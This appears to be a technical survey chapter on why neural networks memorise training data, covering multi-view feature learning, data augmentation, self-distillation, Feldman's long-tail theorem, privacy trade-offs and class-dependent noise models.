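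Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether photographs contain several features that are each sufficient for classification. They froze the first part of a trained network, split that part's output channels into eight groups and trained a new upper part on each group. With ResNet-28-4, average accuracy fell only from 79.10% to 76.88%, and the accuracy of an eight-network ensemble fell from 82.64% to 82.24%. An eighth of the channels is therefore enough to classify images almost as accurately as all of them. The experiment does not show the other half of the account, that networks memorise the images whose features they have missed.

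One result only partly fits the theorem. If distilled students had learned every feature, averaging them would not raise accuracy further. Averaging ten ResNet-34 students raised it from 73.57% to 75.60%, which means that the students still missed different features. The gain was smaller than the 5.2 points from averaging the original networks.

### Features that few images show

In the multi-view model both features are common, and the network neglects one because it usually appears alongside the other. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies features that are neglected because they are rare. In its example, most cows in a set of pictures face right, and a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the others.

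Each image in their model shows one of K features, all of length 1, and feature k appears in a share ρₖ of the n training images. Another patch contains Gaussian noise of length about σ. The activation function is again a power q of small inputs. By the same calculation as in the race between signal and noise, the time to learn feature k is proportional to 1/ρₖ, and the time to memorise one image's noise is proportional to n/σ^q. The network therefore memorises the images with feature k if

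nρₖ is much smaller than σ^q.

The signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ, so this is the earlier threshold on n·SNR^q with n replaced by nρₖ, the number of images that show the feature.

With q = 3 and σ = 4, the threshold is about 64 images. If 980 of 1,000 cows face right and 20 face left, the network learns the right-facing feature and memorises the 20 left-facing images through their noise. A linear averaging rule needs far fewer images. In a million dimensions, and without misleading background features, it can learn any feature that appears in more than about 0.05% of the images, so 20 would be more than enough.

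*Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. Adding a mirror image of every cow gives 1,000 cows facing each way, well above the threshold. In the theory, the alteration also scrambles the noise, so the network would have to memorise each copy separately. Shen and colleagues proved that without augmentation, when the network first fits every training image, its test error is at least close to half the total share of the rare features, because it does no better than chance on new images that show them. If augmentation makes all features equally frequent, the error approaches zero as the dimension grows.

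Shen and colleagues also tested the idea in a small convolutional network on synthetic inputs of 15 pixels, where the feature could appear at any position. Adding examples with the feature at one favoured position often left test accuracy unchanged or lowered it, unless the noise was very strong. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, training on a fixed set of 50,000 images, half of them altered copies of the other half, gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 50,000 different images. The researchers argue that one altered copy per image is too few to teach the network a general rule about shifts or reflections, so the benefit more likely comes from changing how easily the network learns particular features.

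Augmentation can also make a misleading feature harder to learn. In one experiment, many cat pictures had a row of random pixel values added to their upper half, and many dog pictures had one added to their lower half. Moving the row up or down by at most two pixels in each epoch improved accuracy on clean test pictures, even when the row stayed in its own half and so still revealed the class.

### Cutting and mixing patches

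Shen and colleagues' theorem describes the network only when it first fits all the training images, and leaves open whether the network would learn the rare features with longer training. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, proved that in a similar model it would not, even if the number of steps grew as a large power of the dimension. Their model has common, rare and extremely rare features, and each image has one patch of strong noise and several of weaker noise. Under ordinary training, the network learns the common features and then fits the remaining images through their strong noise, after which the gradients are too small for it to learn anything else.

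Cutout, a form of augmentation, hides random parts of each image. Some altered copies then lack the strong noise patch, so the network has to fit them using the remaining patches. It learns the rare features but not the extremely rare ones, because it memorises the weaker noise faster than it learns those features, and there are too many weaker noise patches to hide at once. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Oh and Yun proved that CutMix leads the network to learn all the features.

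In the simulation, the three kinds of feature appeared in 80%, 15% and 5% of the 300 training images. For these shares, the theorems give test accuracies of 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix. The simulated networks learned exactly the features that the theorems predict, although the settings did not meet all the theorems' technical conditions.

A network trained with CutMix still memorises all the noise. At the lowest possible loss, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, whether it contains a feature or noise, yet the network classifies new images almost perfectly. Memorising noise therefore stops feature learning only when it removes the error that drives learning, and a network trained on mixed labels cannot remove that error by confidently predicting a single class. Flipping labels during training similarly allowed feature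 learning to continue.

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) proves that hiding features can have the same effect as distillation in the multi-view model. Hiding a feature turns some images with two features into single-view images, which have only one, so the network has to learn both features. Test accuracy on single-view images then rises from about 50% to nearly 100%.

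### The objection from repeated self-distillation

If a student adds its own features to its teacher's, a second student taught by the first should do even better. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* over three rounds on CIFAR-10. One round nearly always helped, even with strong teachers, but further rounds did not steadily improve accuracy. The accuracy of a ResNet18 trained without augmentation went from 95.57% to 95.84%, then to 95.60% and 95.59%. Pham and colleagues concluded that the multi-view account may not be enough to explain self-distillation. They also found that ensembles always outperformed the students they taught, whereas the theorem gives both the same tiny upper bound on error.

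The multi-view model can explain part of this. Under the model, each round of self-distillation should halve the error from missed features, so each gain should be half the previous one. A first gain of 0.27 points should be followed by one of about 0.13, which is similar to the variation between runs. Allen-Zhu and Li had already reported that repeated self-distillation brought only "very incremental" gains. The ResNet18 results with augmentation roughly fit this pattern, with accuracy starting at 97.15% and ending between 97.38% and 97.44% in all three settings.

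The results without augmentation do not fit the theory. ResNet18 lost nearly all of its first-round gain in the second round in all three settings, but a student that kept its teacher's features would not get worse. Pham and colleagues also found that students' outputs became more like their teachers' with every round. This suggests that later students add few features of their own, which the theory does not predict.

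They proposed that self-distillation works by finding *flatter minima*, meaning weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. On CIFAR-10, first-round students were flatter than their teachers, but later students were not consistently flatter than earlier ones. Their results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, contradict the flatness explanation. The first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but slightly less flat on both of their measures, and the second student was the flattest but less accurate than the first.

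### Recent tests with language models and adapters

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). They estimated that the loss of a single well-regularised model would fall no lower than 3.43, however large the model. For an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was 3.34. This limit fell to 3.27 when each member trained for longer with less regularisation, although this made the members worse individually.

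Distilling an ensemble of eight such models into a single student of 300 million parameters also lowered the loss, to 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Self-distillation brought a model of the same size to about 3.43.

Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view model to explain these results, and suggest that more overfitted ensemble members may learn more varied features. They did not check which features each model had learned. An ensemble's lower loss is weak evidence that its members learned different features, because averaging also makes mistakes less confident, as it did in Cheng and Spiegel's networks trained on random labels. Kim and colleagues' accuracy results are stronger evidence. After further training of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text, average accuracy on three mathematics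 benchmarks was 35.8% for one model and 40.6% for an ensemble of eight.

Different seeds do not always produce different features. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) examines 15 *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to an already trained network, which were used to predict brain scans. The adapters' weights were nearly at right angles to each other, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The part unique to each adapter had almost no correlation with the scans, so averaging over seeds barely helped. Changing the underlying network did help. This is compatible with the multi-view account, because adapters that start from the same trained network already share most of its features, which leaves little for the seed to change.

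*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of networks trained from scratch do substantially better when training explicitly rewards the members for learning different features than when the members differ only in their random seeds. If so, networks with different seeds often miss some of the same features, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's model a few networks are enough to find them all.

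## A long tail of rare subpopulations

The networks in the previous section often fitted images with rare features by storing their noise, which did not help them classify new images with the same features. Most results on benign overfitting show only that fitting every label can be harmless. Feldman proposed a model in which fitting is necessary, and proved that any learner that leaves rare examples unfitted, whatever its training method, has a higher test error than the best possible learner.

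### The model

Feldman divides the data into N *subpopulations*, such as gulls photographed from below or buses seen from behind. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. The *frequency* of a subpopulation is the probability that a new input belongs to it. In long-tailed data, most subpopulations are rare, but together the rare ones make up a sizeable share of the data. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found this pattern in SUN, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. It held both across object classes and across the ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden.

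The model draws a frequency for each subpopulation from a list of possible frequencies, then rescales them to add up to 1. It draws the labels separately. The learner receives n labelled examples and may know the list, but does not know which subpopulation has which frequency. In the simplest version, each subpopulation is a single point that can appear more than once in the examples. Nothing about a point itself reveals how common it is, so the learner can only count how often it appears.

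### How common is a kind seen once?

A *singleton* is a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation. Fitting it is useful only if the subpopulation is likely to turn up again. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). If we average α over the possible frequencies, using these probabilities as weights, we get the expected frequency of a subpopulation given one sighting:

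τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

A subpopulation that appears once in n examples often has an expected frequency below 1/n, because a long tail contains many subpopulations rarer than that and a few of them appear by luck. In a *Zipf distribution*, for example, the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, the expected frequency is 0.23/n for a subpopulation that never appeared, 0.47/n for one that appeared once and 1.09/n for one that appeared twice.

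Feldman also showed that τ₁ is at least a fixed fraction of 1/n, however large n is, if a fixed share of the probability lies in subpopulations with frequencies close to 1/n. If subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n hold a share W of the probability, then τ₁ is at least W/(5n).

If no subpopulations have frequencies around 1/n, singletons can be plentiful even though fitting them barely improves accuracy. Suppose that the training set has n = 50,000 examples, that a fifth of the probability lies in subpopulations rarer than 1/(2n²), and that all the others have frequencies above about 26/n. The common subpopulations then almost always appear many times, so a singleton almost certainly comes from the very rare group. A learner that fits none of the singletons loses at most 0.002 percentage points of accuracy.

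### The theorem

Let U₁ be the number of singletons that the trained model gets wrong. If all labels are correct, Feldman proved that on average

test error ≥ lowest achievable test error + τ₁U₁.

Similar terms count the subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on. The averages are over the random frequencies and labels as well as the training sets.

The proof relies on the data model drawing frequencies and labels independently. Once the learner has its training set, the labels carry no information about the frequencies, so the expected frequency of a subpopulation depends only on how often it appeared. A trained model that gets a subpopulation wrong makes an error on every new input from it, which adds that expected frequency to the expected test error. The best learner therefore repeats the label it saw for every subpopulation in the training set and picks the most probable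 label for every other one. It can do this without knowing the list of frequencies.

The lowest achievable error is above zero, because no learner can be sure about subpopulations it has never seen. In the Zipf example with ten equally likely classes, this minimum is about 15%. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and a learner that only guesses their labels has an error about 7 percentage points higher. With two classes, where a guess is right half the time, the minimum is 8.5% and guessing the singletons' labels adds 4 percentage points.

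### A worked example

Suppose there are n = 50,000 training examples and 20% of the probability lies in subpopulations that each have frequency 1/n. There are 10,000 of these subpopulations. Each appears exactly once in the training set with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is close to 1/e, or 37%. So about 3,680 of them are singletons, and together they account for 3,680/50,000, or 7.4%, of new inputs.

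If there are many classes, a learner that ignores the singletons will get nearly all inputs from their subpopulations wrong, so fitting them raises accuracy by about 7.4 percentage points. The gain is 6.6 points with ten classes and 3.7 with two.

Another 37% of the 10,000 subpopulations never appear in the training set, so even the best learner has to guess on a further 7.4% of new inputs. The remaining 26% of subpopulations appear at least twice.

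### Why the best learner also stores outliers

Suppose another 20% of the probability is spread over 500 million subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/n². They supply about 10,000 training examples, almost certainly all from different subpopulations. The training set then has about 13,680 singletons from the two groups, of which only 27% are worth fitting. Fitting the other 10,000 raises accuracy by about 0.0004 percentage points.

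A learner given the frequencies could skip those 10,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. With only the list, it cannot pick them out from the 13,680 examples that each appeared once. If it leaves out half of these singletons, it loses on average half of the 7.4 points. The theorem gives the same total, because τ₁ has fallen to 0.27/n while the number of singletons has risen.

For the same reason, standard bounds on the generalisation gap cannot justify memorisation. A bound that does not use the list of frequencies has to hold even when every singleton is an outlier, and in that case fitting the singletons brings no benefit. Feldman points out that anyone who used such a bound to decide how many labels to store would store none of the singletons' labels.

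Wrong labels change the calculation only slightly. If a class chosen at random from many replaces 20% of training labels, the label on a singleton is still right about 80% of the time. No other label is nearly as probable, so predicting the observed label is still the best choice. The gain from fitting the singletons in the worked example falls from 7.4 to about 5.9 points. In general, Feldman's theorem multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a margin, which is the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. The argument does not extend to wrong labels in well-represented subpopulations.

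The weak point is the assumption that a learner cannot tell from an input how rare it is. A person can often see that a photograph is too blurred to recognise and unlikely to resemble anything in the test set. If a learner could do the same, it could leave some outliers unfitted without losing accuracy.

### From repeated points to similar inputs

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so fitting one matters only if it changes predictions on others. Without that link the theorem would fail, because anyone could change a trained model's answers on the exact training inputs without affecting its test error. Feldman therefore assumes *coupling*, meaning that the model's prediction on a training example must resemble its predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. Not fitting a singleton then increases test error by τ₁ times a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the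 coupling.

Nearest-neighbour rules have this property when the members of a subpopulation lie close together. Feldman proved that linear classifiers with large margins also have it if inputs from the same subpopulation overlap substantially and inputs from different ones are nearly at right angles. Subpopulations scattered around random centres meet this condition when the dimension is somewhat above n², which many benign-overfitting theorems also assume.

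Coupling is a plausible guess for deep networks because they resemble these two methods. Feldman's model gives the increase in test error from not storing labels. It does not describe gradient descent or how a network stores a label, and a look-up table could meet its requirements as well as a network could. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory on image datasets by removing memorised examples, as described in a later section on measurements.

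### What limits on memorisation cost

Fitting a singleton requires memorising it only if the other examples do not reveal its label. If they reveal nothing and there are ten equally likely classes, a model trained without the example is wrong 90% of the time. A training method that keeps every memorisation score at or below 0.5 can lower this error rate to 40% at best, and this limit reduces accuracy by about 2.9 points in the worked example. Strong regularisation and model compression can both impose such limits.

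*Differential privacy* deliberately limits memorisation. It guarantees that changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. Feldman shows that even a weak form, which protects only the label and only in a single prediction, prevents a model from fitting singletons reliably. With ten classes and no other clues, the model can predict a singleton's label correctly with probability at most about e^ε/10. For ε = 1 this is 27%, and accuracy in the worked example falls by about 5.4 points. Feldman expects better methods to close only part of the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training.

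Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for groups with less data or more variety. Feldman calculated the loss in accuracy for ten classes, with subpopulation frequencies that follow a Zipf distribution and memorisation scores of at most 0.5.

| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
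| Fewer examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines the first two groups, the same limit reduces accuracy for the smaller group by more than twice as much as for the larger one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed a similar effect in 2019, when private training reduced accuracy most for poorly represented groups. Feldman suggests using weaker regularisation for such groups, or a weaker privacy guarantee if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk.

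Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, connected this effect to gradient descent. Their images have a signal patch and a noise patch, and the noise pattern differs between classes, so memorising it can help. The usual private training method shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise to every step. Zhang, Xie and colleagues showed that shrinking the gradients slows the growth of the filters' response to an example's noise, while the added noise disturbs what the filters have stored. Test error is then significantly higher on long-tailed inputs than on the data as a whole. They define the long tail as inputs whose noise strongly activates the filters of a network trained without privacy, whereas Feldman defines it as rare subpopulations.

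*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that suppressing memorisation without private training also lowered accuracy on classes with fewer than about 80 training images.

### When prior knowledge makes memorising unnecessary

A learner that can already predict many of the labels has less to memorise. Suppose that earlier training lets it label 80% of the useful singletons correctly before it trains on them. It still has to get all of them right, but it needs to memorise only the remaining 20%, and without memorisation it would lose about 1.5 points instead of 7.4.

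Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, found thresholds for a similar effect in linear regression with at least as many features as examples. The learner knows the *prior*, the probability distribution from which the true weights were drawn, and the labels have noise of variance σ². A learner that found the true weights would have a training error of σ², so Cheng and Barber treat a training error well below σ² as memorisation. Their criterion applies to the whole training set, unlike Feldman's score for a single label.

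The most accurate learner averages over all weight vectors, giving more weight to those that are more probable in light of the data. Cheng and Barber proved that its training error lies between

σ⁴/(V + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/J + σ²).

V is the variance of the part of the label that the true weights explain. J is the *Fisher information* of the prior, which is large when the prior changes sharply, such as when it concentrates on a few directions. 1/J is never larger than V. Any learner whose training error differs from the best learner's has a higher prediction error, so these limits show how closely a good learner should fit.

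Memorisation is necessary if the noise variance σ² is at most 1/J, and heavy overfitting is harmful if σ² is at least V. For example, with twice as many independent features as examples and a Gaussian prior that favours no direction, V = 1 and J = 2. When σ² = 0.1, the best learner's training error is between 9% and 17% of the noise variance, so it fits most of the noise. When σ² = 4, its training error is between 80% and 89% of the noise variance, so it fits little of the noise.

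A more informative prior changes the best training error even if the noise stays the same. If the prior restricts the true weights to a known subspace with one dimension for every ten examples, the best training error at low noise is about 90% of σ². The model has as many weights as before, but the prior rules out most of the directions in which they could vary.

This suggests that, in Feldman's result, the learner has to store what it sees when the other labels give no information about a singleton's label, because it then has no low-dimensional structure to exploit. Storing is less useful when the other labels give a lot of information. Cheng and Barber's thresholds apply only to linear regression with a known prior, and they don't cover σ² between 1/J and V, where the best ratio of training error to noise can rise and fall as the noise increases.

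### Learned features and single examples

Learned features might offer another way to avoid memorisation, since they let a network apply what it learned from common examples to rare ones. In *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022) studied a data model in which such features are essential.

Each input is a nine-word sentence. The vocabulary has 150 words, divided equally among five hidden concepts, such as dairy, vegetable and meat. Each of 1,000 categories has two sequences of concepts, a familiar one that generates several training sentences and an unfamiliar one that generates only one. The test consists of new sentences from the unfamiliar sequences. In a shortened version, the training sentence might be "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" and the test sentence "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce". The two sentences have different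 words at every position, so a learner can match them only if it has learned which words share a concept.

Laurent and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbour rule applied to any features fixed in advance fails at least 98.4% of the time, on average over all possible tasks of this kind. With features that replace each word with its concept, the same rule makes no errors. A network that learned its features from five familiar sentences and one unfamiliar sentence per category classified 99.8% of the unfamiliar test sentences correctly. A nearest-neighbour rule applied to the network's features did equally well, so the network succeeded because of the features it learned.

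The network still has to memorise. The data model chooses each unfamiliar sequence at random, so the other sentences do not reveal its category. Without the one training sentence that contains the sequence, the network would have to guess among 1,000 categories. By Feldman's definition, that sentence's memorisation score must therefore be close to 1. The learned features provide coupling by spreading the stored label from that sentence to every sentence with the same concepts.

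In other data, learned features can remove the need to memorise. If a network has learned that beaks and feathers indicate a bird, it may label its first penguin correctly. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on the learner's representation and need not match categories that people would name. Better features can merge a rare subpopulation with a common one, so that its only example is no longer a singleton.

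Memorised rare examples may also be useful in combination. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved in a linear setting that a model can use them to label combinations absent from its training data.

### Storing details that do not matter

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which take only a few bits each. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) showed that an accurate learner may also have to store most of the input, including details irrelevant to the task.

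In one task, an input is a string of d bits and the label is the index of the subpopulation it comes from. Each subpopulation fixes a few bits, and the other bits are random. There are as many subpopulations as training examples, so about 37% of them appear exactly once. A learner cannot tell from one example which bits are fixed.

Suppose each string has 10,000 bits and each subpopulation fixes 500 of them. Two strings from the same subpopulation agree on those 500 and on about half of the rest, or about 5,250 in all. Strings from different subpopulations agree on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A learner that keeps the whole training string can usually recognise a new member of its subpopulation, because the difference of 250 bits is five standard deviations. If the learner keeps only half of the bits, the difference falls to about 3.5 standard deviations, and among 1,000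 subpopulations a string from a wrong one will often match better. Although 95% of the stored bits are irrelevant, the learner cannot safely discard them because it cannot identify them.

Brown and colleagues proved that every learner with nearly the lowest possible error must retain on the order of nd bits about its training examples. This is a constant fraction of all the information in the examples, and it excludes anything the true distribution alone would reveal. For some of these tasks, someone who knew the distribution could write down a nearly optimal model whose size grows only with the logarithm of d.

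In a second task, which roughly imitates language modelling, the learner predicts the next bit of a string after seeing noisy beginnings of similar strings. A near-optimal model for this task must contain almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples. The theorem does not show that an attacker could extract this information efficiently. But in experiments with the first task, simple attacks that only queried trained classifiers recovered more than 97% of the bits of singleton examples on average.

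These proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which is not true of language or images. Brown and colleagues believe that weaker versions would hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot separate the two. The proofs also count only singletons. With k equally common subpopulations, raising the number of examples from k to about k log k makes singletons disappear, and the result then gives no useful bound.

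In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) removed the second limitation. In their simplest problem, a learner receives n points from a Gaussian cluster and has to distinguish new points of that cluster from background noise. The cluster's centre lies at a distance of order d^(1/4) from the origin, just far enough for one example to suffice. The linear classifier for two noisy clusters began to work at the same scale. They proved that any accurate learner must store at least on the order of d/n bits about its examples, beyond what it learns about the cluster.

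A simple method comes close to this minimum when n is below about √d. It averages the n examples and keeps only about d/n of the coordinates. With one example, each coordinate is such a weak clue that the learner needs nearly all of them. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in each coordinate, so fewer are enough.

In a mixture of many such clusters, each adds to the total storage required by an amount that depends on how many examples it has. A cluster with ten examples still requires about a tenth as much storage as a cluster with one, so a learner may have to memorise a great deal even when the dataset has no singletons. For this Gaussian problem, the only way to reduce the required storage without losing accuracy is to collect more examples of each cluster.

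## Memorised details that help on new inputs

In the patch models described so far, the stored noise of a training example does not help the network classify new inputs, because the noise has the same distribution in every class. Feldman's frequency argument shows that fitting rare examples can improve generalisation, but it does not explain how a trained network uses stored details to get new inputs right. Two recent data models offer possible mechanisms. In one, noise vectors from the same class overlap more than noise vectors from different classes. In the other, each rare detail is a feature that recurs in new combinations.

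### Noise that differs between classes

Xu and Chen built the first model in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. An input again consists of a signal patch and a noise patch, and there can be more than two classes. Each class k has its own signal vector uₖ, and these vectors are at right angles to each other. The noise has mean zero and is at right angles to every signal, but its covariance depends on the class, so it is strong in different directions for different classes. Handwritten sevens, for example, vary in whether they have a bar through the stem, and zeros vary in width.

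Each noise vector is still unique to its example. A linear rule can't use the noise to tell two classes apart, because ξ and −ξ are equally likely within each class. The class information is in the size of the inner products between noise vectors. Suppose there are two classes of 10,000-dimensional inputs. Each class has 100 directions of its own in which its noise has a standard deviation of 5, and in all other directions the standard deviation is 1. The inner product of two noise vectors averages zero, but its typical size is about 269 if they come from the same class and about 122 if they come from different classes.

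The filters for a class mostly store noise from that class's training examples. The noise in a new input overlaps this stored noise with random signs, so some filters respond positively and others negatively. The ReLU removes the negative responses, and the sum of the positive ones grows with the size of the overlaps. The filters for the correct class therefore tend to produce the larger total. This works only if the filters of a class differ from one another, since otherwise they could all respond negatively. In the proof, they differ because their starting weights are random, and at least a tenth of a class's filters respond positively to almost any new input of that class.

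### The noise correlation ratio

Let nₖ be the number of training examples in class k, and Vₖⱼ the mean squared inner product of a noise vector from class k with one from class j. On a new input of class k, the noise stored from class k produces a response of typical size √(nₖVₖₖ), up to a common factor, and the noise stored from class j produces one of size √(nⱼVₖⱼ). The *noise correlation ratio* compares the squares of the two:

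Γₖⱼ = nₖVₖₖ / (nⱼVₖⱼ).

In the example above, with equally large classes, the ratio is 4.9. If both classes had the same noise, it would be 1.

The signal has a ratio of its own,

Rₖⱼ = nₖ²|uₖ|⁴ / (nⱼVₖⱼ),

because each of the nₖ examples adds |uₖ|² to the response in the same direction. When the noise is equally strong in all directions and the classes are equally large, this is a multiple of n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d), the quantity that decided between benign and harmful overfitting for Kou and colleagues.

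Xu and Chen proved that, with high probability, gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen value. The test error on class k then depends on the two ratios.

If Rₖⱼ exceeds a certain constant for every other class j, the network classifies class k using the signal, with a test error of at most Σⱼ exp(−cRₖⱼ), where c is a constant.

If Γₖⱼ is above a certain constant for every other class j, the network can use noise to classify some inputs of class k. These are the *L-long-tailed* inputs, whose noise produces a response in the correct class's filters at least of order L times the typical response. The test error on these inputs is at most Σⱼ exp(−cL²Γₖⱼ), where c is another constant.

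If both ratios are below a constant for some other class, the overfitting is harmful, because the test error on class k is at least a fixed amount no matter how low the training loss is.

When only Γ is large, the second result covers only the class's long-tailed inputs. The theorem also requires more than ten times as many filters per class as there are training examples. Another condition requires overlaps within a class to be within a constant factor of overlaps between classes. When classes are the same size, this condition limits Γ, so the second bound can be very small only if L is large.

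More data helps the two routes differently. Doubling the size of every class doubles R, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of examples while the interfering noise grows only as the square root of that number. Γ stays the same because both responses it compares come from noise.

### When a larger class hurts a smaller one

Both ratios have nⱼ in the denominator, so enlarging class j raises the bound on the error for class k. In the example, making class j ten times larger while class k stays the same lowers Γₖⱼ from 4.9 to 0.49. Class j's filters then hold so much noise that they respond more strongly than class k's own filters to the noise in a typical class k input. Xu and Chen stress the effect on long-tailed inputs, which can depend on noise for a correct answer.

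They offer this as an explanation for a 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that discarding part of the majority group's data can give a low error on a minority group. The two settings match only loosely, because Sagawa and colleagues studied misleading correlations, where the majority and minority groups can belong to the same class, whereas here the groups are different classes.

The theorem makes the effect plausible but does not prove it, since a higher upper limit on the error does not imply a higher error. Xu and Chen's synthetic experiments do not settle the question either, because all classes had the same number of examples.

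### Synthetic and real images

For those experiments, Xu and Chen generated five classes in 1,000 dimensions, with 100 training examples per class, and trained a network with 100 filters per class for 20 epochs. They varied the length of the signal from 0.001 to 3.8 and the noise correlation ratio from 1 to 1,400. Test accuracy rose with both. At high ratios, accuracy on all new inputs, not only long-tailed ones, was close to the best possible even when the signal was almost zero. Results were similar for Gaussian and uniform noise.

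They also varied the number of examples per class from 10 to 200. When the ratio was only 1.2, the network had to rely on the signal, and more data raised accuracy. When the signal had length 0.000001, adding data left accuracy roughly constant, as the formula for Γ predicts.

These networks had far fewer filters than the theorem requires, and the noise was extreme. Xu and Chen changed the ratio by strengthening the noise in a single direction for each class. A ratio of 1,400 requires a standard deviation of about 28 in that direction, compared with 0.5 in all the others. In effect, each class then has a second signal whose sign and strength vary from input to input. A ReLU network can learn such a signal by using some filters for each sign, much as it did with the XOR data. Xu and Chen use the term *implicit features*, which describes the data better than "noise" does when the ratio is this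 high.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they estimated the overlaps from the covariance of the images in each class and found large noise correlation ratios. They also used the theory to define a score that can be computed without a trained network. An image's score is how much the sum of the squared entries in its class's covariance matrix falls when the image is removed. Scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects scored high.

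They then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring images and trained standard networks on the rest, LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Removing high-scoring images lowered test accuracy significantly more. This fits the theory, but other theories predict it too. Under Feldman's account, for instance, removing unusual images would lower test accuracy whether or not a network reuses their noise.

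The score measures a slightly different kind of rarity from Feldman's. In a large class, an image's score is roughly proportional to δ·Σδ minus the class average of δ·Σδ, where δ is the image's difference from the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix. An image therefore scores high if it is extreme in a feature that varies a lot across the class, such as slant, but would score low if it were odd in a way that no other image shares. This fits Xu and Chen's mechanism, because stored noise can help only where new inputs have similar noise. However, a singleton from a rare subpopulation need not be extreme in a feature that varies across the class.

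### What the definition of "long-tailed" costs

In Feldman's model, some subpopulations are rare before training. Xu and Chen's data contain no rare subpopulation, because all inputs of a class come from one distribution. Which inputs count as long-tailed depends on the trained network, and could change if it were trained from another seed. For a single filter and Gaussian noise, about 2% of inputs produce a response more than two standard deviations above average, and about 0.1% produce one more than three above.

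This makes part of the second result true by construction, because the definition selects inputs to which the correct class's filters respond strongly, and a network tends to classify such inputs correctly. The proof adds that the other classes' filters respond less strongly to these inputs when Γ is large. That is a real result about training, but it is weaker than a guarantee for inputs that are rare by some independent standard. The definition excludes an unusual input whose noise does not match the stored noise, even though such an input may be what people mean by a long-tail case.

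Xu and Chen reply that definitions relative to a model are common, and cite Feldman and Zhang's influence scores. But those scores, like Feldman's memorisation score, depend on how models perform when trained without a given example, whereas Xu and Chen's definition selects inputs that produce a strong correct response.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues, whose study of private training uses the same data model, avoided some of the circularity by defining long-tailed inputs with a different network from the privately trained one that their results concern. Their experiments also compare networks that store much noise with networks that store little, a comparison missing from Xu and Chen's theorem. With a ratio of 1,400 and a signal of length 0.5, ordinary training produced responses to the signal and to the noise that were similar in size. Private training reduced the response to noise to well below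 the response to the signal, and below zero.

Across a range of settings, privately trained networks were nearly as accurate as possible when the signal was strong, but did much worse when it was weak, whatever the noise correlation ratio. So the accuracy that ordinary networks had reached with a weak signal depended on memorised noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xie and colleagues ranked test images by Xu and Chen's training-free score. Ordinary networks did about equally well on high-scoring and low-scoring images, while private ones did much worse on the high-scoring images.

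### Rare features that appear in new combinations

Stored noise helps in Xu and Chen's model because a new input resembles the stored ones in a statistical way. Zhou and colleagues studied details that recur exactly. Their inputs have d possible features, such as the objects that may be present in a picture. Feature i appears with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and takes the value 1 or −1 when it does. The probabilities follow a power law: pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), with a ceiling of 1, and the scale is such that an input has at most about s features on average. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus label noise of variance σ²:

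y = x·β + ε.

The learner has far fewer training examples than features and uses the minimum-norm solution. The label is a sum, so if the learner can find the weights of two rare features, it can predict the label of an input that contains both, even if no training example did.

With the sizes from Zhou and colleagues' simulation (1,000 examples, 10,000 features and s = 5) and α = 2, only 17 features are common, meaning that each is expected to appear at least ten times in the training set. About 840 of the examples contain only common features, about 146 contain exactly one rare feature, and about 14 contain more than one. Of the 9,983 rare features, about 80 appear at all, and about 49 of these appear exactly once.

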